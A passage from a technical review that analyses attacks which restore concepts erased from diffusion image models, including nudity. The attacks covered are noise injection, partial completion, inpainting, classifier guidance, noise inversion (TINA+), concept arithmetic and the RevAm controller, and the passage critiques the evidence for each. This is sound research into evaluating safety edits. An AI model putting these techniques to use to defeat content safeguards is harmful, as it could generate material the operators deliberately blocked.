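| ESD-x | 3.6 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 |
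| RECE | 4.0 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

Lu and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 version adds a test that steers sampling with a classifier and puts more weight on tests that don't change the text. A third-party summary of this version covers six methods and lists the same accuracies for them as the preprint does on noise injection and five-step completion, so these results probably didn't change.

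### Noise injection

In noise injection, the sampler adds extra Gaussian noise to the latent after each denoising step. An ordinary stochastic sampler also adds fresh noise, but it puts back less of the predicted noise to compensate, so the latent keeps the noise level that the network expects. The formula in the preprint by Lu and colleagues breaks this balance. If it multiplies the fresh noise by $\lambda$, the noise left in the latent has a variance of about

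$$1-\alpha_{t-1}+\lambda(\lambda-1)\,\sigma_t^2$$

as long as $\lambda\sigma_t^2$ is less than $1-\alpha_{t-1}$. The network expects a variance of $1-\alpha_{t-1}$. In the single-number example with $\alpha_{t-1}=0.36$ and $\sigma_t\approx0.51$, doubling the fresh noise raises the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.08. The network then treats the latent as cleaner than it is, and sampling leaves its usual path. Too much extra noise remains visible in the finished image, which limits how far the test can go.

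The results fit the expectation that extra noise defeats avoidance more easily than removal. With added noise, the erased concept appeared more often by about 27 percentage points for both versions of ESD and 17.5 for UCE, but by only one or two for STEREO and gradient ascent. Noise injection recovered the concept more often than UnlearnDiffAtk for ESD-x, ESD-u and RECE. Textual inversion was more effective than noise injection against UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD.

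The preprint also shows individual images in which noise brings back a church after textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk have failed, and it lists gradient ascent and STEREO among the models where this happened. The project page for the conference version by Lu and colleagues instead says that this works particularly for UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u. The narrower claim fits the averages better, since 1.1% for STEREO and 2.7% for gradient ascent allow only a few such cases.

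Lu and colleagues' proof sketch about adding noise during sampling contributes little beyond these measurements. They assume that deterministic sampling has zero probability of producing the concept, so that only added noise makes it possible. But a deterministic sampler also starts from Gaussian noise, which can take any value. In continuous time, with a well-behaved velocity field, each possible final latent can be reached from exactly one starting noise. Every region of final latents therefore has a positive probability even without added noise.

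### The effect of repeated tries

According to the preprint, Lu and colleagues measured the accuracies for noise injection by generating 24 images for each prompt, with different amounts of noise, and keeping only the one with the highest CLIP similarity to the concept. They don't describe any such selection for the ordinary-prompt rates.

Selection could raise the rate even if the extra noise did nothing. Suppose every image from the UCE model had an independent 4.4% chance of showing the concept. A set of 24 images would then contain at least one such image 66% of the time, since $1-0.956^{24}\approx0.66$, which is three times the 21.9% that Lu and colleagues measured. The real effect of selection is probably smaller, because some prompts may produce the concept often and others never, and the classifier may not detect the concept in the image with the highest CLIP score. If the same 4.4%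 of prompts always produced the concept and the rest never did, more tries would add nothing. The measured rate lies between these extremes, so repeated tries alone could explain the rise.

The same calculation gives upper limits of 59% for ESD-x and 62% for RECE, also above the measured rates. The limit for ESD-u is 21%, below the measured 27.7%. But the preprint reports an uncertainty of about 0.7 points on ESD-u's ordinary rate of 1.0%, and a true rate of 1.7% would raise the limit to 34%.

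It is unclear how many tries produced the results. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, describes keeping the best of five images over a wider range of noise levels. Yet its CLIP scores for noise injection match the preprint's after rounding for all five methods that appear in both. Two separate experiments with different settings would be unlikely to agree so closely, so both papers may describe the same images. With five tries, the upper limits fall to 20% for UCE, 17% for ESD-x and 5% for ESD-u, so repeated tries could explain most of UCE's result but not the results for ESD.

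The preprint includes one useful comparison, with samplers that add only the usual amount of noise:

| Sampler | ESD-u | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM with $\eta=1$ | 13.8 | 20.6 | 18.3 |
| DDPM | 13.0 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Noise injection | 27.7 | 30.7 | 21.9 |

The first two rows use essentially the same sampling rule, so the gaps between them roughly show how much the results vary by chance. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they also kept the best of several images for these samplers. If they did, the extra noise accounts for about 15 points in ESD-u, 10 in ESD-x and 5 in UCE, and the rest of each rise comes from ordinary randomness and selection. If they scored single images, switching to a standard stochastic sampler would make the concept return several times as often. That would arguably be the more important finding, because leak rates measured with a deterministic sampler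 would then be far too low for other common samplers.

The CLIP scores in this comparison are less reliable, apparently because of a copying error. The scores listed for noise injection match the workshop paper's scores for textual inversion to two decimal places, and they differ from the noise-injection scores elsewhere in the preprint.

A fair control would give the ordinary sampler the same number of tries, with new seeds and the same CLIP selection. Reporting the rate across all the images, before selection, would separate the effect of the noise from the effect of choosing the best result. Injecting the same noise into the unedited model, for which the preprint gives no score, would show how much the noise damages images in general. Doing the same with a model trained without the concept would show how often noise and selection together lead to a false detection.

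### What partial completion measures

Lu and colleagues credit the idea of partial completion to an earlier paper by Sen Sharma, Sarkar and colleagues, *Unlearning or Concealment?* (2024). Partial completion produces much higher recovery rates than noise injection for four of the seven methods, and its contrast with prompt attacks is largest for RECE. The prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk recovers the concept from RECE's model only 7.2% of the time, but the rate is 36.5% when the original model runs just the first 5 of 50 steps. RECE's repeated edits all change how the network responds to text embeddings, so it makes sense that they protect less well when the concept is already present in the latent.

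Running the original model for ten steps instead of five adds 19 points for UCE and 17 for ESD-x, but only 4 for ESD-u. UCE and ESD-x edit only the layers where the prompt enters the network, and those layers may matter less once the early steps have fixed the image's layout. ESD-u trains the other layers, which may continue to suppress the concept.

The results don't give a consistent ranking of the methods. Task vectors resist completion better than STEREO after ten original steps (6.1% against 21.2%), while STEREO resists noise injection better (1.1% against 11.0%).

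The main objection to partial completion is that the latent already contains the concept when the erased model receives it. Even a very noisy latent can carry a lot of information. Suppose the partial image contributes only 1% of the variance, so each number in the latent has a signal of about 0.1 and noise of about 1. No single number would reveal the image, but in a latent of 10,000 numbers, the signals together shift the latent by 10 standard deviations in the direction of the partial image. The erased model may then only need to sharpen a church that the original model has largely laid out.

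Residual capacity also depends on how likely the erased model is to reach a church-like start on its own. If a model turns 62% of these starts into churches but reaches such a start in one run out of a thousand, it produces churches this way in 0.06% of images.

General damage seems too small to explain why the model edited by gradient ascent rarely finishes the concept from the same kind of latents. That model still scores 52% on unrelated concepts, compared with 78% for the unedited model on the tested ones. Damage of this size would lower the completion rate by about a third, but the rate after ten steps of the original model fell from 78% to 3.2%. The damage could be worse close to the erased concept, and the same concern applies to STEREO, whose model scores 53% on unrelated concepts. Even so, finishing the image appears to require something in the weights that gradient ascent disrupted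 and UCE left in place.

Other controls could separate the contribution of the latent from that of the weights. In one, the erased model would finish the same latents with an empty prompt. If churches appeared just as often, the latent would be supplying most of the concept. In a second, the model would start from a partly formed barn with a prompt for a church. If it produced a church, the latent could not have supplied one. A third would measure general damage directly by testing whether the model can still complete partial images of unrelated concepts.

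Partial completion isn't a practical attack in this form, since anyone who can run the original model doesn't need the erased one. An attacker could create a similar latent by adding noise to a photograph of a church, but the photograph would then supply the concept, as the original model does in partial completion.

### Inpainting and classifier guidance

Inpainting gives the model even more context. Lu and colleagues covered the centre of an image of the concept, about a fifth of its area, and had each model fill the gap. The classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results from erased models, compared with 78% for the unedited model. These figures are weak evidence about erasure because the classifier was given the whole image, including the part that was never covered. Gradient ascent reached 62% even though Lu and colleagues describe its filled-in regions as having little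 or no meaningful content. The classifier's accuracy with the centre left blank would be a useful baseline.

They also calculated CLIP scores for the filled region alone, which avoids the problem. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. Textual inversion rarely recovers a concept from the task vector model, yet that model could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. ESD-u scored lower than gradient ascent, although its model returns the concept much more often under noise injection and partial completion. CLIP also measures general resemblance, so these scores don't measure how often the filled region shows the concept.

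The classifier-guidance test in the conference version is more direct. Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on noisy latents to estimate how likely a latent is to contain the erased concept. At each sampling step, they moved the latent in the direction that most increased this estimate.

The following accuracies come from a third-party summary of the conference paper by Lu and colleagues. The summary's figures for the other tests agree with the preprint.

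| Method | Noise injection | Classifier guidance | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
| RECE | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Task vector | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

Together, the prompt, classifier guidance and added noise reverse nearly all of the erasure in UCE and ESD-x, bringing both close to the unedited model's 78%. STEREO again looks more vulnerable in a stronger test, since noise and classifier guidance each achieve little alone but reach 20% together. Adding noise to classifier guidance makes little difference for RECE and task vectors.

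The classifier supplies some information about the concept, but the low rate for gradient ascent suggests that it can't make just any model produce the concept. Selection may also matter, because the summary says that Lu and colleagues searched over 24 guidance strengths. These accuracies don't measure how often a single strength chosen in advance would work.

Lu and colleagues conclude on the project page that models edited with UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u still encode the concept but weakly guide away from it, and that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence for those three methods is fairly consistent, even if retries inflate the noise results. RECE, task vectors and STEREO are harder to classify because their resistance depends so much on the test. All of the results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and cover only objects and art styles, so they may not carry over to rectified-flow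 models or to concepts such as violence.

### Ordinary sampler settings

Changing the number of sampling steps or the scheduler, which sets the noise levels and the update rule, disturbs sampling less than injecting noise does. Users routinely choose both settings to trade speed against image quality, so an erasure method should work across the usual range of each.

The number of steps could matter especially for defences that act during sampling. *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that leaves the diffusion model's weights unchanged. During sampling, a classifier examines the prompt embedding and the current latent. If it detects an unwanted concept, a second network shifts the relevant parts of the embedding towards something harmless. The number of steps determines which noise levels the classifier encounters and how often the defence can intervene. In the paper's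 threat model, the attacker controls only the prompt, so the operator controls the sampler settings. As with SLD, someone who controls the sampler could switch the defence off.

Sampler settings could also affect attacks that supply an image. *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes RECALL, an attack that leaves the text prompt unchanged and adds an input image. RECALL adjusts this image until the erased model's noise predictions resemble those for a reference picture of the concept.

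The choice of scheduler may make little difference to RECALL, because its input image already contains part of the reference picture and any standard scheduler should preserve much of that information. The effect of the step count is harder to predict. RECALL adjusts the image at successive steps of a fixed DDIM schedule and stops when the concept returns, so a longer schedule could give the attack more chances to succeed. Isolating the sampler's own effect would require keeping the adjusted image fixed and changing only the number of steps used to generate the final picture.

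## Experiments that search for a starting noise

An attacker can leave the prompt and the sampling steps unchanged and search only for a starting noise from which the model draws an erased concept, such as a church. The simplest method is to try random seeds, which is enough to bring back some erased concepts. A more directed search starts with a picture of the concept and uses inversion to find a starting noise from which the model reproduces that picture.

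### Running the sampler backwards

Rearranging the DDIM rule gives the noisier state $x_t$ in terms of the cleaner state $x_{t-1}$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1}+\left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t(1-\alpha_{t-1})}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\right)\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$$

The unknown $x_t$ appears on both sides of the equation because the network takes it as input to estimate the noise. Standard inversion instead evaluates the network at $x_{t-1}$, assuming that neighbouring states give nearly the same estimate.

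In the single-number example, with $\alpha_t=0.25$ and $\alpha_{t-1}=0.36$, the sampler went from 1 to 1.08 using an estimated noise of 0.5. The inversion formula gives $0.833\times1.08+0.199\times0.5\approx1.00$. If the network's estimate at 1.08 is 0.6 rather than 0.5, the result is 1.02. The next step then starts from 1.02, evaluates the network at a latent that isn't on the trajectory, and adds another error. After 50 such steps, the recovered noise may be far enough off that sampling from it gives a different image.

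Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TINA+* that inversion is less accurate without text, because a prompt constrains the noise predictions and small errors compound quickly when the prompt is empty. They show an example in which even the unedited model fails to reproduce its target. But a prompt can make inversion less accurate, because a high guidance scale magnifies the errors in both the conditional and unconditional predictions. With an empty prompt the two predictions are identical, so the guidance scale has no effect.

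### The likelihood of the recovered noise

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) tested the hypothesis that a properly erased model has no starting noise that is both likely and able to produce a good image of the concept. The experiments applied nine erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, including ESD, UCE and AC. Of the other six, Forget-Me-Not weakens the network's attention to the concept, and SPM inserts small adapters that block the concept. SalUn and Scissorhands change the weights that matter most to the concept, EraseDiff treats erasure as a two-level optimisation problem, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts.

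For each picture, they ran a more accurate form of inversion on the erased model, with the picture's caption as the prompt, and then sampled from the recovered noise. They measured the match by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which rises by 10 decibels when the squared pixel error falls tenfold. For churches, PSNR was between 28.7 and 28.8 decibels for every model, erased or not, an error of about 4% of the brightness range. A classifier recognised a church in 96% of the reconstructions from each model. Because the results were so similar across models, the remaining error probably comes mostly from the autoencoder.

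The second measurement concerns the noise itself. Under the Gaussian distribution that the sampler draws from, a latent of $D=16{,}384$ numbers has a negative log-likelihood of

$$-\log p(x_T)=\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi+\frac{\lVert x_T\rVert^2}{2}$$

so it depends only on the length of the latent. Random draws have a length close to 128 and a score of about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The all-zero latent scores about 15,000, which makes it the most likely point of all, but Rusanovsky and colleagues found that it gives a poor image, because the network never meets such an input in training. What counts is therefore whether a score is typical.

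They compared three sets of scores: those of the noise recovered from pictures of the erased concept ($E$), those of the noise recovered from reference pictures of other things ($R$), and those of random draws ($\mathcal N$). The earth mover's distance (EMD) between two sets is the least total movement that turns one histogram into the other, and the relative distance is

$$d=\frac{\mathrm{EMD}(E,\mathcal N)}{\mathrm{EMD}(R,\mathcal N)}$$

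A value near 1 means noise for the erased concept is about as typical as noise for the reference pictures. A high value would indicate successful erasure.

| Method | Church | Parachute | Garbage truck | Tench (a fish) | Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.06 | 2.17 | 1.98 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| ESD | 2.00 | 2.43 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 1.77 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 1.96 | 2.12 | 1.83 | 0.53 | 1.18 |
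| SPM | 2.01 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 0.50 | 1.37 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.02 | 2.15 | 1.98 | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| SalUn | 1.78 | 1.77 | 1.71 | 0.49 | – |
| EraseDiff | 1.89 | 2.04 | 1.71 | 0.47 | – |
| Scissorhands | 2.17 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | – |
| UCE | – | – | – | – | 1.51 |
| AC | – | – | – | – | 1.70 |

Most of the variation in the table comes from the choice of pictures, since the unedited model's relative distance is already 2.06 for churches and 0.52 for tench. Erasure rarely increases this distance. The clearest exceptions are Scissorhands on tench, which doubles it, and ESD on parachutes.

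The ratio can also hide damage. When EraseDiff erased nudity, the distance for the erased concept rose to five times the unedited model's, but the distance for reference pictures rose to fourteen times, so the ratio fell from 1.37 to 0.54. Taken alone, the lower ratio would mean that the edit had made nudity easier to produce. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) measured an FID of about 233 for an EraseDiff model with nudity erased, against 17 for the unedited model, and describe it as drawing a clothed person whatever the prompt. If Rusanovsky and colleagues used the same or similar weights, their model could barely draw anything but a clothed person, yet it still reconstructed its targets at 34.1 decibels, compared with 34.2 for the unedited model.

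Rusanovsky and colleagues also searched for several starting noises for the same picture. Because many slightly different latents decode to nearly the same image, the researchers took ten unrelated photographs, adjusted each one's latent until it decoded to the target, and inverted the resulting latents to recover the starting noises. For five church pictures, the match fell to about 23 decibels, and the average cosine distance between the recovered noises was 0.62, compared with nearly 1 for unrelated noises. ESD's relative distance was 4.47 for churches and 6.57 for Van Gogh, compared with 2.94 and 4.89 for the unedited model, so ESD did make the noise less typical in this harder test.

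They infer that the starting noises for one picture lie on a sphere around the noise found by direct inversion, because in one example the distances to it average 152 and vary by only 2%. But near-constant distances are normal in a space of 16,384 dimensions, where even independent random draws are almost always about 181 apart. The result still shows that blocking a single starting noise would achieve little.

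### Inversion without a prompt

Most erasure methods change how the model responds to a prompt, so inversion with the concept's name as the prompt tests both the edited link between text and image and what the model can still draw. TINA (Xiang et al., 2026) removes the text condition by using an empty prompt for both inversion and generation. It limits compounding errors by correcting each state until it satisfies the exact relation between neighbouring states.

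The same group then found that TINA still succeeded when they replaced the noise predictor with an untrained, randomly initialised one. A detector recognised Van Gogh's style in 60% of the reconstructions and the singer Taylor Swift in 88%. With plain inversion, the figures were 48% and 86%.

A network that always predicts zero noise shows how this can happen. Inversion then only shrinks the latent at each step. If $\alpha_T$ is 0.01, the recovered "noise" is the original picture's latent multiplied by 0.1, and sampling scales it back up.

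TINA+, the successor, guards against this by checking the squared length of each state, which Xiang and colleagues call its energy. For a picture $x_0$ with noise added in the usual way, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_t\rVert^2=\alpha_t\lVert x_0\rVert^2+(1-\alpha_t)\,D$$

This energy normally rises towards $D$ as the noise increases, but on the random network it fell. TINA+ penalises trajectories whose energy drops far below the expected value. It also starts from a slightly noised copy of the picture, because the check is unreliable when there is almost no noise. With both changes, success on the random network fell to 0% for both concepts. With only the noised start, it was 28% and 60%.

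Xiang and colleagues tested TINA+ on twelve erasure methods, using target pictures that the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 had generated. The table compares the attack success rates of TINA+ and UnlearnDiffAtk. MACE, also in the table, combines edits to the cross-attention layers with small adapters.

| Method | Church, UnlearnDiffAtk | Church, TINA+ | Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
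| Forget-Me-Not | 98 | 92 | 56 | 70 |
| SPM | 94 | 90 | 88 | 74 |
| ESD | 66 | 90 | 32 | 60 |
| SalUn | 68 | 90 | – | – |
| EraseDiff | 50 | 94 | – | – |
| Scissorhands | 4 | 90 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 8 | 92 | 2 | 68 |
| STEREO | 10 | 78 | 0 | 46 |
| AC | – | – | 77 | 72 |
| MACE | – | – | 56 | 72 |
| RECE | – | – | 64 | 72 |

TINA+ also outperformed UnlearnDiffAtk on the other concepts, averaging 92% for nudity, 89% for parachutes, 79% for garbage trucks and 75% for tench, while UnlearnDiffAtk averaged between 32% and 57%. Against STEREO, five prompt attacks failed completely on the faces of three celebrities, but TINA+ recovered the faces in 94%, 46% and 64% of cases. In 42 of 50 attempts, it also recovered parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based diffusion model that Xiang and colleagues had edited with ESD.

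For churches, TINA+ succeeds at nearly the same rate against eight erasure methods whose resistance to prompt attacks ranges from almost none to almost complete. These include STEREO, which noise injection hardly affected. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the methods cut the link between words and images but leave the visual knowledge in place. Another explanation is that the test succeeds on almost any model that generates images well.

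### Prompts, embeddings and noise compared

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, compared three kinds of input on the same models. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler, which trains against adversarial prompts. An attacker without access to the erased model has to compute the embedding or noise on a similar model, which in these tests was the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. The figures give the percentage of images in which a detector found the erased object.

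| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Noise from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Noise from the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Noise from the erased model, concept named | 57.5 | 91.2 | 59.7 |
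| Noise from the unedited model, concept named | 39.5 | 34.7 | 28.0 |

Receler's training protects it against Ring-A-Bell and against embeddings from the unedited model, but hardly at all against inverted noise. Plain inversion with an empty prompt was enough for rates above 90%, although Xiang and colleagues call it too inaccurate for this purpose. The two findings are compatible if the errors blur details of a particular picture and still leave a recognisable airplane. (Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which adds noise to the parts of the latent where the concept appears.)

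Noise from the unedited model shows more about what each edit changed because it isn't fitted to the erased model. UCE alters only how the network responds to text, and with an empty prompt the UCE model follows the original path to the object 95% of the time. The ESD model follows that path 57% of the time, so ESD's edit must also change predictions that don't involve the concept's name.

Weng and colleagues repeated the empty-prompt test with noise from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and obtained rates of 89.9% for ESD, 78.1% for UCE and 90.5% for Receler. They attribute the higher rates to noise from a different model falling outside the region where the erased model learned to suppress the concept. This explanation doesn't fit UCE, whose rate fell by 17 percentage points.

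Searching for a starting noise is little help to users of an ordinary hosted service, because a seed doesn't let them supply their own noise.

### What a reconstruction can prove

An idealised deterministic sampler pairs each final latent with exactly one starting noise. A given church picture therefore has a starting noise even in a model trained without pictures of churches, so finding that noise doesn't show that a model retains information about churches after erasure.

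Inversion through the erased model also tends to cancel the edit. Running the sampler backwards from a picture finds a starting noise that offsets the edit's effect on the trajectory, so the forward run still arrives at the picture. The benchmark by Weng and colleagues shows this for UCE. When the edited model was given a prompt naming the concept, the object came back in 91% of images with noise found by inverting through that model, but in only 35% with noise found through the unedited model, a search that does not compensate for the edit.

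Likelihood is a better criterion than reconstruction, provided that it is the likelihood of the image. For a deterministic sampler that is

$$\log p(x_0)=\log p(x_T)+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial x_T}{\partial x_0}\right|$$

The last term depends on how strongly the sampler squeezes or spreads nearby latents on the way to the image. Rusanovsky and colleagues measure only the first term, which is misleading on its own in the idealised model with one church and one barn. The most likely starting noise in that model is exactly zero. By symmetry, the sampler stays at zero and ends at an image halfway between the two buildings. The model has almost no chance of producing this image, because all the neighbouring noises lead to the church or the barn.

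Comparing with reference images removes some of this difficulty, since both sets of pictures pass through the same model. But the comparison works well only if the erased concept is the sole difference between the two sets. Rusanovsky and colleagues took their reference pictures from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They say they gathered the concept pictures by following the UnlearnDiffAtk protocol, which, according to Xiang and colleagues, generates them with Stable Diffusion 1.4. If so, the comparison partly measures the difference between generated pictures and real ones.

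One of their tests shows that the likelihood of the noise does respond to unfamiliar images. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. The noise scored about 23,890, roughly seven standard deviations above a typical draw, while the noise from the intact picture scored 23,050, about two below. The model also reconstructed the shuffled picture poorly, at 15 decibels. But for a model that has learned houses and towers, a shuffled picture is much more unfamiliar than a church would be, so this single example doesn't show how the measure would treat a plausible object the model hasn't learned.

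The energy constraint in TINA+ applies the same kind of check to the whole trajectory, because energy is also squared length. It rules out the shrunken picture that the random network relied on. But a recovered noise of the right length can still contain a faint picture that guides the sampler, as a very noisy latent can in partial completion.

Xiang and colleagues looked for such structure by projecting the recovered noises onto two dimensions. The noises for four concepts didn't form separate groups, but the network's internal activations did, which the researchers interpret as a sign of residual knowledge. Both results are weak evidence, because two-dimensional plots can miss a faint signal and the activations might separate only because the inputs came from different kinds of pictures.

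The random network is also a weak control because it can't draw anything. We can't infer from its failure under TINA+ how often the test would succeed on a capable model that had never seen a church. Such a model may be able to assemble one from stone walls, windows and a pointed roof. That ability might still matter for safety, but it isn't something an erasure method failed to delete.

Images that the attacker hasn't supplied would be stronger evidence that a model retains an erased concept. Polowczyk and colleagues inverted several pictures of an erased concept and blended pairs of the recovered latents along an arc that preserves their length. An ESD model then generated new images of the concept from these blends. However, they stopped the inversion before the latents became pure noise, so each blend still contained information from two pictures, and the sampler may have done little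 more than merge them.

Polowczyk and colleagues also compared ESD with MACE. After inversion, ESD reproduced forbidden pictures, while MACE's reconstructions drifted away from them. They call these outcomes short-term and long-term forgetting, respectively. Their evidence is a set of example images, and it conflicts with the results of TINA+, which recovered nudity from MACE in 93% of cases and from ESD in 86%. More accurate inversion may overcome the drift, in which case the drift would depend as much on the inversion method as on the erased model.

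They also used the inverted and blended images to train a small adapter on top of each erased model. Their recovery score is the share of the lost accuracy that this training restores. For churches, it was 75% for Forget-Me-Not and SPM, 72% for ESD, 62% for SalUn and 51% for EraseDiff, but only 18% for AdvUnlearn and 2% for Scissorhands. This training changes the weights, so the scores don't measure what a starting noise alone can do. But they do distinguish between methods whose TINA+ results are within a few points of one another.

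AdvUnlearn helps explain the disagreement. Polowczyk and colleagues themselves describe it as training the text encoder, so the noise predictor presumably retains all its information about churches. If so, TINA+'s 92% is correct, and the recovery score is low because the text encoder still blocks the word. Polowczyk and colleagues nevertheless class AdvUnlearn as long-term forgetting, in which the original knowledge has been replaced.

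For Scissorhands, which changes the image network itself, a 90% success rate with TINA+ and a 2% recovery score leave the question open. An experiment like the one Pham and colleagues ran with handwritten digits might settle it. One would train two models that differ only in whether their training data included churches, then run the same inversion on both. Mixing the recovered noise with increasing amounts of fresh noise would show how far each model could move from the supplied picture and still draw a church.

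## Attacks that steer every sampling step

Inversion attacks set only the starting noise. An attacker who controls the sampling loop can instead adjust the trajectory at each step, so that many small changes add up. The difficulty is choosing the direction of these changes. Researchers have derived it from the model's predictions for other prompts, from scores given to finished images, and from a picture of a similar object.

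### Combining predictions for several prompts

Concept arithmetic uses the fact that a diffusion model can follow several prompts at once if the sampler adds or subtracts the guidance for each. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024) pointed out in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models* that suppressing the guidance for "zebra" does not necessarily remove the zebra's direction from combinations of other prompts.

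Let $g^*(c)$ be the original model's guidance for concept $c$, the scaled difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. For some concepts this guidance is roughly additive, so that the guidance for a sports car is close to the guidance for "car" plus the guidance for "fast". Petsiuk and Saenko describe the erased model's guidance as a mixture:

$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y+(1-\lambda(c))\,g^*(c)$$

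Here $y$ is the replacement that the erasure method trains the model towards, and $\lambda(c)$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the edit affects concept $c$. They hypothesise that $\lambda$ is close to 1 at the erased concept and decreases for concepts further from it, because the training constrains only that concept and perhaps a few neighbours.

Now let $c$ be a zebra and $d$ something unrelated, such as a cake. If the edit leaves cakes alone and affects the combination of the two with strength $\lambda$, then

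$$g(c+d)-g(d)=(1-\lambda)\,g^*(c)+\lambda\,\big(y-g^*(d)\big)$$

With $\lambda=0.3$, the result contains 70% of the original zebra guidance plus an unwanted remainder. Petsiuk and Saenko prove that the remainder vanishes as the distance between $d$ and $c$ goes to infinity. Real concepts are only finitely far apart, so it takes experiments to tell whether the remainder is small enough.

Another version applies to methods such as AC that redirect the concept to an anchor $a$. If the edit doesn't affect the anchor itself, then

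$$g(c)-g(a)=(1-\lambda(c))\,\big(g^*(c)-g^*(a)\big)$$

Suppose the method replaces zebras with horses and $\lambda$ is 0.9 for zebras. A tenth of the original difference between a zebra and a horse then remains, in the same direction, and stronger guidance can amplify it. The subtraction also pushes the image away from the anchor, so this version of the attack works badly when the anchor includes the erased concept, as "robot" includes R2-D2. Petsiuk and Saenko therefore advise defenders to choose broad anchors.

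Petsiuk and Saenko tested ESD, UCE and AC on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with objects such as churches and zebras. For nudity, they tested ESD, UCE and Selective Amnesia, which retrains the model to draw something else in place of the concept. In every case, the attacks made the erased concept return more often. AC regained some resistance when it was trained for 200 iterations instead of the usual 100, which fits the formula if longer training brings $\lambda$ closer to 1. They left out SLD because anyone who can combine prompts can cancel its safety term.

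For objects, they counted an image as a success if its CLIP score exceeded a chosen percentile of the unedited model's scores. This is better than averaging the scores, because a few clear zebras and many vaguely striped pictures can have the same average, but it still measures only how closely an image resembles the object. They also compared the attacked models only with the unedited model's ordinary output. In some nudity tests the attacked models scored higher than the unedited model, so the extra guidance was probably strengthening the concept as well as undoing the edit. Running the same combinations on the unedited model would separate the two effects.

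The attack needs no weights, gradients or example images, only a service that lets users combine prompts with positive and negative signs. To resist it, an edit would have to change the guidance for many concepts. This would move the edit from avoiding the erased concept towards removing it, and make it more likely to damage unrelated images.

### Learned corrections in Flux

Gao and colleagues built RevAm for FLUX.1 [dev]. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small controller that adjusts the erased model's velocity at each sampling step. The controller changes the velocity's length and turns it slightly towards or away from the model's own guidance signal. The rewards are scores that other models assign to the finished images. The attack doesn't alter the model's weights, but the attacker must be able to replace the velocity throughout sampling, which in practice means having the weights.

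The geometry limits what the controller can do. It turns the velocity within the plane that contains the prompted prediction and the guidance signal, so the corrected velocity always has the form

$$v'_t=a_t\,v_\theta(z_t,t,c)+b_t\,v_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

for some numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$. Ordinary guidance also mixes these two predictions. RevAm therefore amounts to a learned schedule of guidance strengths and step sizes, and every direction it uses comes from the erased model.

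This may explain why RevAm works against ESD. If ESD met its training target exactly and left the unprompted prediction unchanged, its guidance for the erased concept would be the original guidance with the sign reversed. The erased model would still encode the concept's direction, and a controller could learn to turn away from the guidance signal. A real ESD model only approximates this. The largest turn that Gao and colleagues allow is smaller than ESD's deflection at every step they measured, so RevAm can't restore the original velocity in one correction and must accumulate corrections across steps.

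The table gives the percentage of 109 prompts from the I2P benchmark for which the NudeNet detector found nudity in the generated images. ESD-1 and ESD-3 are variants of ESD with different training strengths, and EAP is a method designed to protect the concepts most sensitive to the edit.

| Model | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | RevAm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited FLUX.1 [dev] | 44.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
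| AC | 32.1 | 85.3 | 94.5 |
| ESD-1 | 21.1 | 76.1 | 95.4 |
| ESD-3 | 14.7 | 70.6 | 91.7 |
| EraseAnything | 29.4 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| EAP | 44.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |

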